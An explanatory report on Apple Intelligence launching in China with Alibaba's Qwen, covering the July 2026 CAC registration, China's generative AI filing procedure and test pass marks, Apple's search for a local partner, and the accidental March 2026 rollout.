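# Alibaba's Qwen in Apple Intelligence in China: the July 2026 approval and what followed

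## What was announced in July 2026, and who are the parties?

On 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a list of seven generative AI services that had completed registration for use on smartphones in China. One was Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that Apple builds into its phones, tablets and computers. Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, confirmed the same day that its AI model Qwen would be part of those features for users in China. Apple Intelligence had been available to iPhone owners in the US since October 2024, but Apple had not yet been able to launch it in mainland China, the world's largest smartphone market.

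The notice from the regulator, the CAC, consists of one sentence and a table, as reprinted in the Beijing daily 新京报's *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). The CAC named Apple Intelligence in the sentence and listed the other six services only in the table: Samsung's Galaxy AI and the services of the Chinese phone makers Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. The CAC had never before cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple's registration dates from 8 July, a week before the list was published, as the state portal China.org.cn reported in *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026).

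Journalists called this step a licence, an approval, a clearance or a registration. All four terms refer to a filing with the CAC, which a generative AI service of this kind must complete before it opens to the public.

The CAC's clearance applied only to iPhones, but Alibaba's statement covered four Apple operating systems. Its representative told the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that Qwen would "be integrated into Apple Intelligence experiences" on iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026). These systems run on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset, respectively. TechNode reported that users would be able to use Qwen to understand text and images and to generate content without switching between apps.

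Baidu, the Chinese search company, also confirmed that day that it was working with Apple on AI features for China. Apple made no public comment on its partners, as 可杨 (2026) noted in the Chinese business press article *苹果AI完成国内备案，千问、百度各有合作侧重*. Apple did not announce the partnership until 31 October.

Alibaba's US-listed shares rose about 4% on the news before the New York market opened, according to *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026). The article also reported, incorrectly as it turned out, that the approval covered Siri AI, the rebuilt voice assistant that Apple had announced the month before and could not yet offer in China. Daring Fireball was more careful, noting that none of the day's coverage made clear whether the approval extended to Siri AI. The regulator gave no launch date. When Apple announced its Chinese launch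 in October, it left out Siri AI.

### The companies and the regulator

Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in June 2024. In a press release that September, Apple described it as a "personal intelligence system" that combines generative models with personal context, meaning the information a device already holds about its user (Apple, 2024). The first features were tools for rewriting text, summaries of emails and notifications, a photo tool called Clean Up that removes unwanted objects, and a version of Siri that understands natural speech better. In June 2025, Apple announced Live Translation and let other developers use its on-device model in their own apps (Apple, 2025).

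Siri AI, which draws on Google's Gemini model, belongs to a later generation. Apple appears to have released it on 14 September 2026, based on headlines in its newsroom. Users in China are therefore getting the older generation of features when Apple has already released a newer one elsewhere.

Alibaba uses the name Qwen for a family of AI models and for the chatbot built on them. Chinese filings use the longer name Tongyi Qianwen. A sister model, Tongyi Wanxiang, generates images. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had already said publicly in February 2025 that Apple needed a local partner for its AI services on phones in China and had picked Alibaba after considering several companies. When Apple made its own announcement in October 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised that Qwen would be "deeply integrated into experiences across the Apple ecosystem", according to China Daily's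 *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). That description is generous, because what Apple has built is closer to an optional add-on.

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine and makes the Ernie family of models, is the partner whose role is least certain. An unnamed source told 可杨 that Baidu's work with Apple centres on AI-based search and on improving the Chinese version of Siri. This fits an earlier Bloomberg account, relayed in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025), that Alibaba was the primary partner and Baidu a second local one. But the two companies have not said how they divide the work, and the features that Apple described in October carry Qwen's name, not Baidu's. On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still referred only to Baidu's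 "reported involvement".

The CAC oversees the internet in China and registers generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Providers had filed 346 such services by the end of March 2025, including Baidu's Ernie Bot and the chatbot of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Apple thus followed many other providers, although the category of services that run on the phone itself was new.

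A second authority, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issues the network access licence that every phone model needs before a company may sell it in China. In October 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that the ministry had granted Apple permits to add Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang to the iPhone 18 Pro, the iPhone Duo and earlier iPhones. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) relayed the report and explained that the July clearance was only an initial one and that a consumer launch required more.

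### Models, phones and servers

Qwen, ChatGPT and Apple's own text tools all use large language models. These models produce text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what is likely to come next. They make each prediction using their parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training on enormous quantities of text. Many current models, including Qwen's, also accept images.

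The number of parameters largely determines where a model can run. An on-device model must be fairly small to fit in a phone's memory and run acceptably fast on its chip. When a model runs on the phone, the user's text need not leave it, and the feature can work offline. Because of the memory and speed requirements, Apple Intelligence in China will need an iPhone 15 Pro or newer.

A bigger model can handle harder requests but needs a data centre, so the user's words, photos or documents go to a computer that someone else controls. For a service in China, it matters a good deal who controls that computer and which country it is in.

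Apple (2025) wrote in a February release that many of its models run entirely on the device. Requests that need a larger model go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers, which it designed to extend the iPhone's privacy protections to the cloud.

Outside China there is a third stage, run by OpenAI. Apple's own models can shorten an email, but if a user asks for a new text from scratch, or asks Siri a question that needs broad general knowledge, the phone can offer to pass the request to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. According to iDownloadBlog's *Apple testing iOS 18.6 with possible Apple Intelligence features tailored for China*, the requests that Apple relayed to OpenAI in 2025 included text generation in Writing Tools, some image generation, complex questions to Siri and the analysis of pictures in Visual Intelligence, Apple's camera-based search feature. The link is optional, and a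 user who never turns it on still has the rest of Apple Intelligence.

In China, Qwen fills the place that ChatGPT has elsewhere. In *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*, Constantin (2026) summarised Apple's October announcement as saying that the features run on Apple's own models and that users can call on Qwen from inside Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. Users choose whether to turn on the Qwen extension, and the phone asks for permission before sending Qwen a question, document or image. The July headlines suggested a larger role for Qwen, describing Alibaba's model as "powering" Apple Intelligence, and some reports still credit it with more of the features than Constantin does.

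Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models as open-weight models, which means anyone may download and run their trained parameters. OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their leading models. A company in any country can run an open-weight Qwen model on its own machines without sending Alibaba anything. With the Qwen extension on the iPhone, however, the phone sends the user's request to Qwen, and users can sign in with a Qwen account, so arguments about one do not automatically apply to the other.

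### Why China came last

By March 2026, China was the last part of the world without Apple Intelligence, according to 9to5Mac. This was awkward for Apple because China was its second-largest market by revenue, and Chinese phone makers had built AI features into their handsets well before then.

Apple could offer the same product in country after country, adding languages as it went, except in China. There, a provider has to file a generative AI service with the CAC before the public may use it, and this applied even to Apple's own models. Apple also had to find a domestic company to take over ChatGPT's role, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and China restricts foreign AI technology. According to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*, Apple was unable to release the features in mainland China without an approved domestic AI provider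 as a partner.

In March 2026, Apple Intelligence appeared on users' devices in China. 9to5Mac first reported a launch, then corrected the story, citing the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman. Apple had switched the features on by mistake and soon withdrew them. According to Gurman, they had been ready for months and Apple was still waiting for the regulator. This suggests that engineering was not delaying the launch, at least towards the end. The CAC's list appeared about four months later.

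### From June 2024 to December 2026

- June 2024: Apple announces Apple Intelligence.
- October 2024: Apple releases the first features in the US with iOS 18.1.
- February 2025: Joe Tsai confirms that Apple has chosen Alibaba as its partner in China.
- March 2026: Apple switches the features on in China by mistake and withdraws them.
- 15 July 2026: the CAC publishes Apple's filing, and Alibaba confirms Qwen's role.
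- 14 October 2026: the South China Morning Post reports that the MIIT has granted permits for Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang on iPhones.
- 4 November 2026: Apple opens the features to developers in China in a test version of iOS 27.3.
- December 2026: Apple plans to release iOS 27.3 to the public.

As of 7 December 2026, Apple had not released iOS 27.3 to the public. Developers in China with a compatible iPhone have been able to try the features since 4 November, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). Apple issued a third public beta at the start of December, which AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) described as close to the final version. By 7 December developers had the release candidate, which becomes the public version if no serious fault is found. Hardy (2026), in *Here’s when Apple will launch iOS 27.3*, expected the release within days. The update will bring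 the features to iPhones only. Owners of iPads, Macs and Vision Pro headsets in China will have to wait for Apple to obtain further approvals, even though Alibaba named all four operating systems in July.

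## What must an AI service do before it may operate in China?

A company that wants to offer generative AI to the public in mainland China generally has to test its model against a national standard, send the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and let officials try the product. The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August 2023. The standard sets the pass marks, and its current version has applied since November 2025.

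### The 2023 Interim Measures

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English translation, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They also cover companies that only offer a model through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. Companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A bank may therefore use an unfiled model for its own staff, but a phone maker that puts the same model on its customers' handsets falls under the Measures.

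Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids them to generate anything that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. The ban also covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Providers must also take steps against discrimination and respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation. Many countries have laws against some of these things, but "harming the nation's image" is much vaguer, and the Measures do not define it.

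Under Article 9, a provider is responsible for its model's output as the producer of that content. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. If users use the service illegally, the provider must warn, restrict or suspend them, keep the records, and report this to the authorities as well.

Article 17 of the Measures, the provision that held up Apple, requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" (software-generated text, images, voices and video) already used this phrase, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey for the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The Measures set no threshold for influence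 on public opinion. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a consultancy that sells help with filings, interprets the phrase broadly to cover chatbots, translation tools, image generators and AI functions built into cars and other connected devices.

In practice there are two filings, and many services need both. The algorithm filing describes how the algorithm works and what risks it poses. The generative AI filing, which Chinese officials often call the large model filing, covers the model, its training data and its answers. The CAC's July list recorded generative AI filings.

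### From the provincial office to the CAC

The city government of Guangzhou has published a guide for local companies, the Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, which sets out the large model filing in six steps:

1. The company notifies the CAC's office in its province and obtains the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
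4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model passes, the office sends the case up to the CAC in Beijing. If not, the company corrects its documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

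The file contains the form, the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules staff followed when annotating training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company must also describe its training data and how it moderates content. Officials ask for two kinds of test account, one with the company's moderation and one without it, so they can also see the model's unfiltered answers.

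Officials test the product and can reject it. The English word "filing" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that a company only has to submit a form. Journalists who called the July decision an approval described the procedure fairly.

Sabio warns that a full filing can take several months and that there is no national deadline. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Companies in the city had filed 216 models by then, more than anywhere else in the country. Apple appears to have waited longer than the two-month average, since its features were ready long before its July registration.

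### The tests and their pass marks

Chinese authorities issued the current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document that some older guides still cite. The organisations that drafted the standard included Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud companies, Baidu, Oppo and DeepSeek, but not Apple.

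The "T" in the number means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. But its introduction says that it supports filing and registration, and Sabio describes it as the current technical baseline for a filing, so a company that ignored it would be unlikely to pass. CSET's editors doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

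The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern politics, security and public order, and closely follow Article 4 of the Measures. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information.

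Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it falls under any of the first 29 risks, the developer may not use the source. The developer repeats the check after collection and must then filter all the data. Assessors sample the result.

To test the model's answers, the developer writes three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The standard's minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them about politics, public order and discrimination. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the third has at least 500 that it should not refuse. Assessors draw samples from each bank.

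| What assessors check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
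| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a company has trained a text model on 10 million documents. It must first pass three checks. Assessors read 4,000 of the documents and may find at most 160 bad ones. Software then scans a million and may flag at most 20,000. Next, the assessors ask the model 1,000 risk questions, and at least 900 answers must be acceptable.

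The assessors then ask 300 questions that the model should refuse. It refuses 288, or 96%, which is above the minimum of 285. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 ordinary questions, or 7%, when the limit is 15. The company therefore fails the test of the model's output, because it has to meet every requirement. To pass, the model must answer at least six more of the ordinary questions and refuse at most three fewer of the sensitive ones. Making it more willing to answer in general would probably not work, so the company has to teach it to tell the two kinds of question apart.

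Chance also affects the result with samples this small. A model that refuses exactly 95% of all sensitive questions would pass a test of 300 only slightly more than half the time, while one that refuses 97% would pass about 98% of the time. Developers therefore have a reason to train their models to refuse more than the standard requires, but the 5% limit on refusals of ordinary questions restrains this.

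The 90% mark for clean answers is stricter than it looks, because the questions are designed around the risks and the standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any further processing. A foreign company therefore could not pass by adding a strict filter to a model that failed on Chinese political questions.

The bank of ordinary questions has to include China's political system, its image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". The model must therefore give acceptable answers on these subjects, and a developer cannot pass by having it refuse everything that touches on China. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, objects to the whole approach. Its *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research which found that Chinese standards treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk, and so build political control into the design of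 the model in the name of safety. The list of risks supports this reading, because it includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image alongside pornography and age discrimination.

Additional rules apply to models that run on the device, and Apple could not have met them with a model alone. The phone needs a security module that checks generated content, for instance against a list of keywords, and keeps safety logs. These logs must be either uploadable when the phone is online or exportable on the device. The provider must update the keywords regularly and send out fixes when it finds security flaws in the model.

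### Labels and duties after launch

Article 12 of the Measures requires providers to label generated images and video. More detailed labelling rules and a compulsory standard, GB 45438-2025, have applied since 1 September 2025. According to Sabio, they require two kinds of label. One is visible or audible to the user, such as a notice on a picture or at the start of a video. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the provider, so that others can trace the content. The labels must remain when a user downloads, copies or exports the content, and app stores may ask for proof that they work.

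A service already on the market must also show users its model's name and number, either prominently or on its product page. The Cyberspace Administration of China repeats this requirement in its latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Providers must stay compliant after they pass. Under the standard, they have to update their keyword list of at least 10,000 entries every week and their question banks every month, and repeat their own safety assessment after any important change to the model. They also have to employ monitoring staff and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal material. A provider that trains on what users type must let them turn this off, and the standard recommends placing the setting no more than four clicks away.

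Under Article 21, regulators punish violations according to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws do not cover a case, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, if a provider refuses to make them or the case is serious, suspend the service. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. Sabio notes that missing filings were one of the campaign's targets.

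The rules are still changing. In July 2026 the CAC asked for comments on a complete revision of its general rules for internet services. A separate section on AI covers labelling and would ban forcing people to use AI services, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026).

### The shorter route for products built on a filed model

A company that does not run a model of its own can often avoid the full procedure. If its app passes users' requests directly to a model that someone else has already filed, the company only has to register the app with the CAC's local office. Under the Guangzhou guide, such companies do not have to submit a security assessment report, the most demanding document in the file. Once registered, they receive a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

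The required procedure depends on how far the company changes the model. According to Sabio, a company can still register if it writes its own instructions for the model, and often if it lets the model look things up in company documents. It will generally need a full filing if it changes the model's weights or runs its own copy of an open-weight model. A start-up that installs Qwen on its own servers would need a full filing, while one that sends its requests to Alibaba's filed service would not.

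The registered company remains responsible for its own content controls, privacy practices, labels and handling of complaints. But it does not have to explain where the training data came from or show how the model behaves on 1,000 risk questions, because the model's owner has already done so.

This gives foreign companies a strong reason to work with a Chinese partner. In November 2024, a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process", but that device makers using approved models from Chinese companies would find the procedure "simple and straightforward", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). Apple had reportedly been considering using its own models in China, and 9to5Mac read the remarks as a strong hint that it should not. The official was unnamed and the remarks had no legal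 force, but they match how the two routes work.

Use of both routes has grown. The number of filed services rose from 346 in March 2025 to over 700 by that December, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the year-end figures at 748 filed services and 435 registered apps and functions. By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 filings and 955 registrations. Registrations had more than doubled in ten months, while filings had risen by two thirds. The filings include three more on-device services for phones, filed in September and October, which bring that category to ten.

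These numbers show that the procedure is routine for Chinese companies, but not how hard it is to pass, because the regulator's notices count only the services that passed.

### Does China ban foreign models?

Reports on Apple's approval often gave the impression that China's requirements for generative AI services prevented Apple from using its US models on iPhones there. Techlicious' *China Clears Apple Intelligence for Launch on iPhones*, for instance, cited those requirements as the reason.

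The Interim Measures do not ban foreign models or require a Chinese partner. They apply based on where the users are, regardless of where the company or model comes from. Under Article 20, if a service from outside the mainland does not meet the requirements, the CAC is to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking it. This condition would serve little purpose if every foreign service were already illegal. Article 23 requires foreign investors in generative AI to comply with foreign investment laws, which may restrict them further, but it does not exclude them. Article 7 requires foundation models, the large general models on which other products build, to have "lawful sources", but does not require them to be Chinese.

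The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a February 2024 technical document listed in AGORA, came closer to a ban on foreign models. It required a provider that built its service on another company's foundation model to choose one that the authorities had on file. The rule depended on the filing, not the model's nationality. The current standard, from 2025, no longer contains that rule, and it permits training data from abroad if the developer combines it "reasonably" with domestic data.

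In late 2024 the CAC was preparing an approval process for language models from abroad, according to heise's *Apple Intelligence in China*, a German report on the same Financial Times interview. This suggests that the regulator did not intend to reject them all.

In practice, though, foreign models face considerable obstacles. An app that calls an unfiled foreign model cannot normally use the short route, so the model itself needs a full filing, which requires its owner's cooperation. An American developer, which did not collect its training data with these rules in mind, would have to document that data for Chinese officials, show that no source exceeded the 5% limit under Chinese definitions of illegal content, and get the model to refuse 95% of the questions that China considers off limits. Sabio adds that foreign companies must usually find a suitable Chinese legal entity to apply, obtain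 internet licences and control the transfer of users' data out of the country.

Companies that skip the procedure risk losing access to the market. In July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, the operator of a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that the operator told developers they lacked the licences needed to operate in China. The lawyers concluded that the Measures cover foreign products offered to the Chinese public and apps that merely pass requests to someone else's model.

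Samsung and Apple, the two foreign companies on the July 2026 list, give some evidence of how the regulator applies the rules. Samsung's entry shows little about how it treats foreign models, because Merits & Tree reported the same month that several of Samsung's top phones would carry an on-device model from ModelBest, a Chinese company. Apple's entry is better evidence, since its features in China reportedly run mostly on its own models. If the filing covers those models, a foreign model can pass.

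## How did Apple come to work with Alibaba, and why did it take two years?

Apple first chose Baidu as its main AI partner in China, but was dissatisfied with its models and switched to Alibaba around the beginning of 2025. Apple Intelligence was announced in June 2024 and registered in China 25 months later, in July 2026. Apple spent about eight of those months finding a partner and the other 17 waiting for the CAC. The reason the CAC took so long is less certain. Press reports blamed the US-China trade conflict, but the CAC was also dealing with a new kind of service.

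### Baidu, the first choice

The first reports of talks appeared in March 2024, three months before Apple announced Apple Intelligence. The Wall Street Journal wrote that Apple had discussed using Baidu's generative AI in devices sold in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple in Talks to Use Baidu AI in Chinese iPhones, WSJ Says* (2024). That June, the Journal reported that Apple had also held talks with Alibaba and with Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, but had not reached a deal with anyone, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seeks AI Partner for Apple Intelligence in China* (2024).

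Apple settled on Baidu as its primary partner later in 2024. Baidu already supplied default search results for Safari and Siri. But in November 2024 Apple was still considering its own models as well, according to 9to5Mac's *China tries to exert control over Apple Intelligence launch there*.

Apple's work with Baidu went badly. In December 2024, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that engineers at both companies were racing to adapt Baidu's models for iPhone users. One person with direct knowledge of the project said the models had trouble understanding prompts and answering accurately in common situations. According to MacRumors' *Apple Struggling to Adapt Apple Intelligence for China* (2024), the companies were adapting Ernie 4.0, then Baidu's most advanced model, to work both on the phone and in the cloud.

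Baidu also wanted the model's answers to depend on its training data, while Apple wanted them to reflect how each person used their iPhone. Baidu wanted to save and analyse data from iPhone users, which Apple's privacy commitments forbid. Apple was paying Baidu a fee for its models and had agreed to cover the computing costs. MacRumors noted that Apple's arrangement with OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly costs neither company anything.

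### Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Two weeks after the report about Baidu, Reuters wrote that Apple was talking to Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Three unnamed sources told Reuters the talks were at a very early stage (*Apple in talks with Tencent, ByteDance to roll out AI features*, Business Standard, 2024). ByteDance declined to comment, and Apple and Tencent did not respond.

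On 11 February 2025, The Information reported that Apple had begun working with Alibaba. Gruber (2025) quoted the main passages on his blog, Daring Fireball. Two people told The Information that Apple had started testing Chinese models in 2023 and had chosen Baidu in 2024, but that Baidu's progress fell short of Apple's standards. Two people said that Apple had then assessed models from Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek. One person with direct knowledge of the decision said that Apple had chosen to work with Alibaba.

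DeepSeek was the most surprising company for Apple to reject, since its models had caused a worldwide sensation only weeks before. One of The Information's sources said DeepSeek's team lacked the manpower and experience to support such a large customer. This is plausible, because besides training a good model, a supplier to Apple has to serve a very large number of phones reliably, adapt the model to Apple's software and help with the regulator's tests. Alibaba, by contrast, already ran a large cloud business.

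The Information gave a further reason for choosing Alibaba, according to CGTN's *Alibaba shares soar after reported AI partnership with Apple*. Alibaba's vast data on people's shopping and payments could help it train models and offer more personalised services. Alibaba already had this data from its own customers, whereas in the earlier quarrel Baidu had wanted to collect new data from iPhone users. It is less clear why Tencent and ByteDance lost out.

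### Tsai's confirmation and the first application

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple had chosen the company at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2025. "They want to use our AI to power their phones," he said, according to the Taipei Times (2025), which also reported that Alibaba's shares jumped. He said Apple needed a Chinese partner because of "regulatory issues and things like that", as quoted in The Standard's *Alibaba to supply AI tech for Apple*.

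Some accounts, including *Alibaba Confirms AI Partnership With Apple* (Chen and Shi, 2025), date the speech to 12 February, but the Taipei Times and The Standard both place it on Thursday, 13 February.

Tsai confirmed that Apple had chosen Alibaba, but not why, and the reported reasons still come from one or two unnamed people. He also did not say whether Alibaba would be the only partner. Caixin's *Apple, Alibaba Join Forces to Bring AI to iPhones in China* (2025) reports that three sources had said this was unclear, and Baidu did keep a role.

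By the time Tsai spoke, Apple and Alibaba had submitted to the CAC the features they had developed together, according to the person who told The Information about the partnership. Apple evidently hoped for a quick answer. It had several teams working on the project in China and the US and aimed to launch as early as May 2025, according to heise's summary of a Bloomberg report.

When Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024, it also raised customers' expectations by promising a Chinese version of Apple Intelligence for the following year. Online stores in China said buyers would be able to use the features once they launched there, according to TechNode.

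Apple added simplified Chinese to Apple Intelligence with iOS 18.4 in spring 2025. But as AppleInsider's *China launch for Apple Intelligence seemingly delayed to iOS 18.6* pointed out, supporting a language does not mean supporting a country. A Chinese speaker in California could now use Apple Intelligence in Chinese, while one in Shanghai could not use it at all. In May, Bloomberg suggested that the Chinese launch had moved to iOS 18.6, but Apple released that version without launching Apple Intelligence in China.

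In November 2025, Apple mistakenly put a feedback form for Apple Intelligence on its website that required a phone number with China's +86 country code. The form asked for comments on features including Writing Tools, Clean Up and summaries. Apple then took it down, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form*.

### The accidental launch of March 2026

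In the early hours of 31 March 2026, some people in mainland China with an iPhone 15 Pro or newer running iOS 26.4 found that the "Siri" entry in their settings had become "Apple Intelligence and Siri". They could download Apple's model and turn on features including live translation, Visual Intelligence, Clean Up, writing tools and two image generators, Image Playground and Genmoji, which makes custom emoji. According to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026), users with an iPhone 16 or newer could open Visual Intelligence with the camera button.

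At first it looked like the real launch, and AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence finally rolls out in China* (2026) reported it that way. AppleInsider added a correction at 4:09 pm on 30 March in New York, which was 4:09 am on 31 March in Beijing, so both dates appear in the press.

Apple withdrew the features after about three hours, according to CnTechPost's *Apple pulls AI features in China hours after surprise midnight launch* (2026). Users who had already downloaded the model also lost access. Apple told Chinese media that a software glitch had briefly let devices in China download and enable the features, and that it had fixed the problem. It said the timing of the real launch depended on regulatory approval and that it was "actively pushing" for it.

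The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman had suspected a mistake before Apple explained itself. He argued that Apple would not launch AI in such an important market without an announcement, or in the middle of the night. He also noticed that Visual Intelligence used Google's reverse image search, which finds web pages that match a picture. China blocks Google, so this part of the software could not have worked properly for most people there.

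City News Service described screenshots in which users asked the software which model it was running on and got the reply that it was based on Baidu's Ernie. This is weak evidence because nobody had authenticated the screenshots and language models often misidentify themselves. An Apple support specialist told a Chinese reporter that no details of the underlying model were available.

Even a brief, unintended release could count as offering an unregistered service and lead to penalties under the Interim Measures, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. The CAC registered Apple's service just over three months after the accidental release.

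Some reports from July 2026 place the accidental launch in the wrong month. Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026), for example, dates it to 15 July, the day the CAC published its list. But the same article cites Gurman as saying that the launch was unrelated to the first beta of iOS 26.5, which came out the same day as the launch. Apple released that beta on 30 March, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seeds First iOS 26.5 and iPadOS 26.5 Betas to Developers* (2026). Readers who rely on the July date could wrongly conclude that Apple tried to launch as soon as it had its registration and then had to retreat.

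### Was the software unfinished?

Technical problems delayed Apple in 2024, when Baidu's models were not good enough. They explain much less of the later delay if the features had been "ready to go for months" by March 2026, as Gurman wrote in a post quoted in MacTech's *Apple accidentally rolls out Apple Intelligence in China* (2026). Users' experience largely supports him, since they were able to download the model and try a wide range of features. The feedback form also suggests that Apple was preparing for a launch by November 2025.

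The link to Google is the main evidence that unfinished technical work caused the delay. Apple may have finished the features but not yet replaced every foreign service behind them. But replacing one search provider is a much smaller job than building the whole system, and Apple had little reason to hurry before it had approval. Technical work could therefore have taken up part of 2025, but it probably did not determine when the CAC registered the service.

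### Trade tension or a slow regulator?

The Financial Times offered the best-known explanation in June 2025. Apple and Alibaba had submitted several AI products to the CAC that year, but the applications had stalled. Two people familiar with the matter blamed growing geopolitical uncertainty between China and the US, according to the passage quoted in Christoffel's *China is forcing Apple Intelligence delays as trade war leverage*. One person told the newspaper that reviews of all deals involving American companies were taking longer, especially in areas such as AI, according to iDrop News' *US-China Trade War is Holding Back Apple Intelligence in China*.

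The sources did not go as far as Christoffel's headline, which presents the delay as a deliberate use of leverage. Officials nervous about approving an American product may take longer without anyone planning to trade the approval for something else. iDrop News noted it was unclear whether China was using the applications as a bargaining chip or just examining American companies more closely.

Later events make the bargaining-chip theory less likely. China and the US had reached a trade truce by November 2025, and MacRumors thought Apple might soon get approval as a result. But the CAC did not register Apple's service until July 2026. If the trade war had been the main obstacle, the truce should have helped sooner. General caution about American technology could have outlasted the truce, though, so the Financial Times' sources may still have been right about the slower reviews.

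Washington also had objections to the partnership. *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025) reported in May 2025 that the White House and members of Congress were examining it. By then the first application had been with the CAC for three months.

Apple may have had to wait because the CAC was still working out how to assess on-device models. The national standard's rules for such models took effect only in November 2025, nine months after Apple and Alibaba first applied. Caixin reported that Huawei and Xiaomi received their first clearance of this kind in the same batch as Apple. If the CAC had been holding Apple back only because it was American, its Chinese rivals would probably have received theirs much earlier.

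However, Huawei and Xiaomi were already offering various AI features on their phones by March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026). The lack of a procedure for on-device services evidently did not entirely prevent them from offering AI, so it cannot be the whole reason Apple offered none.

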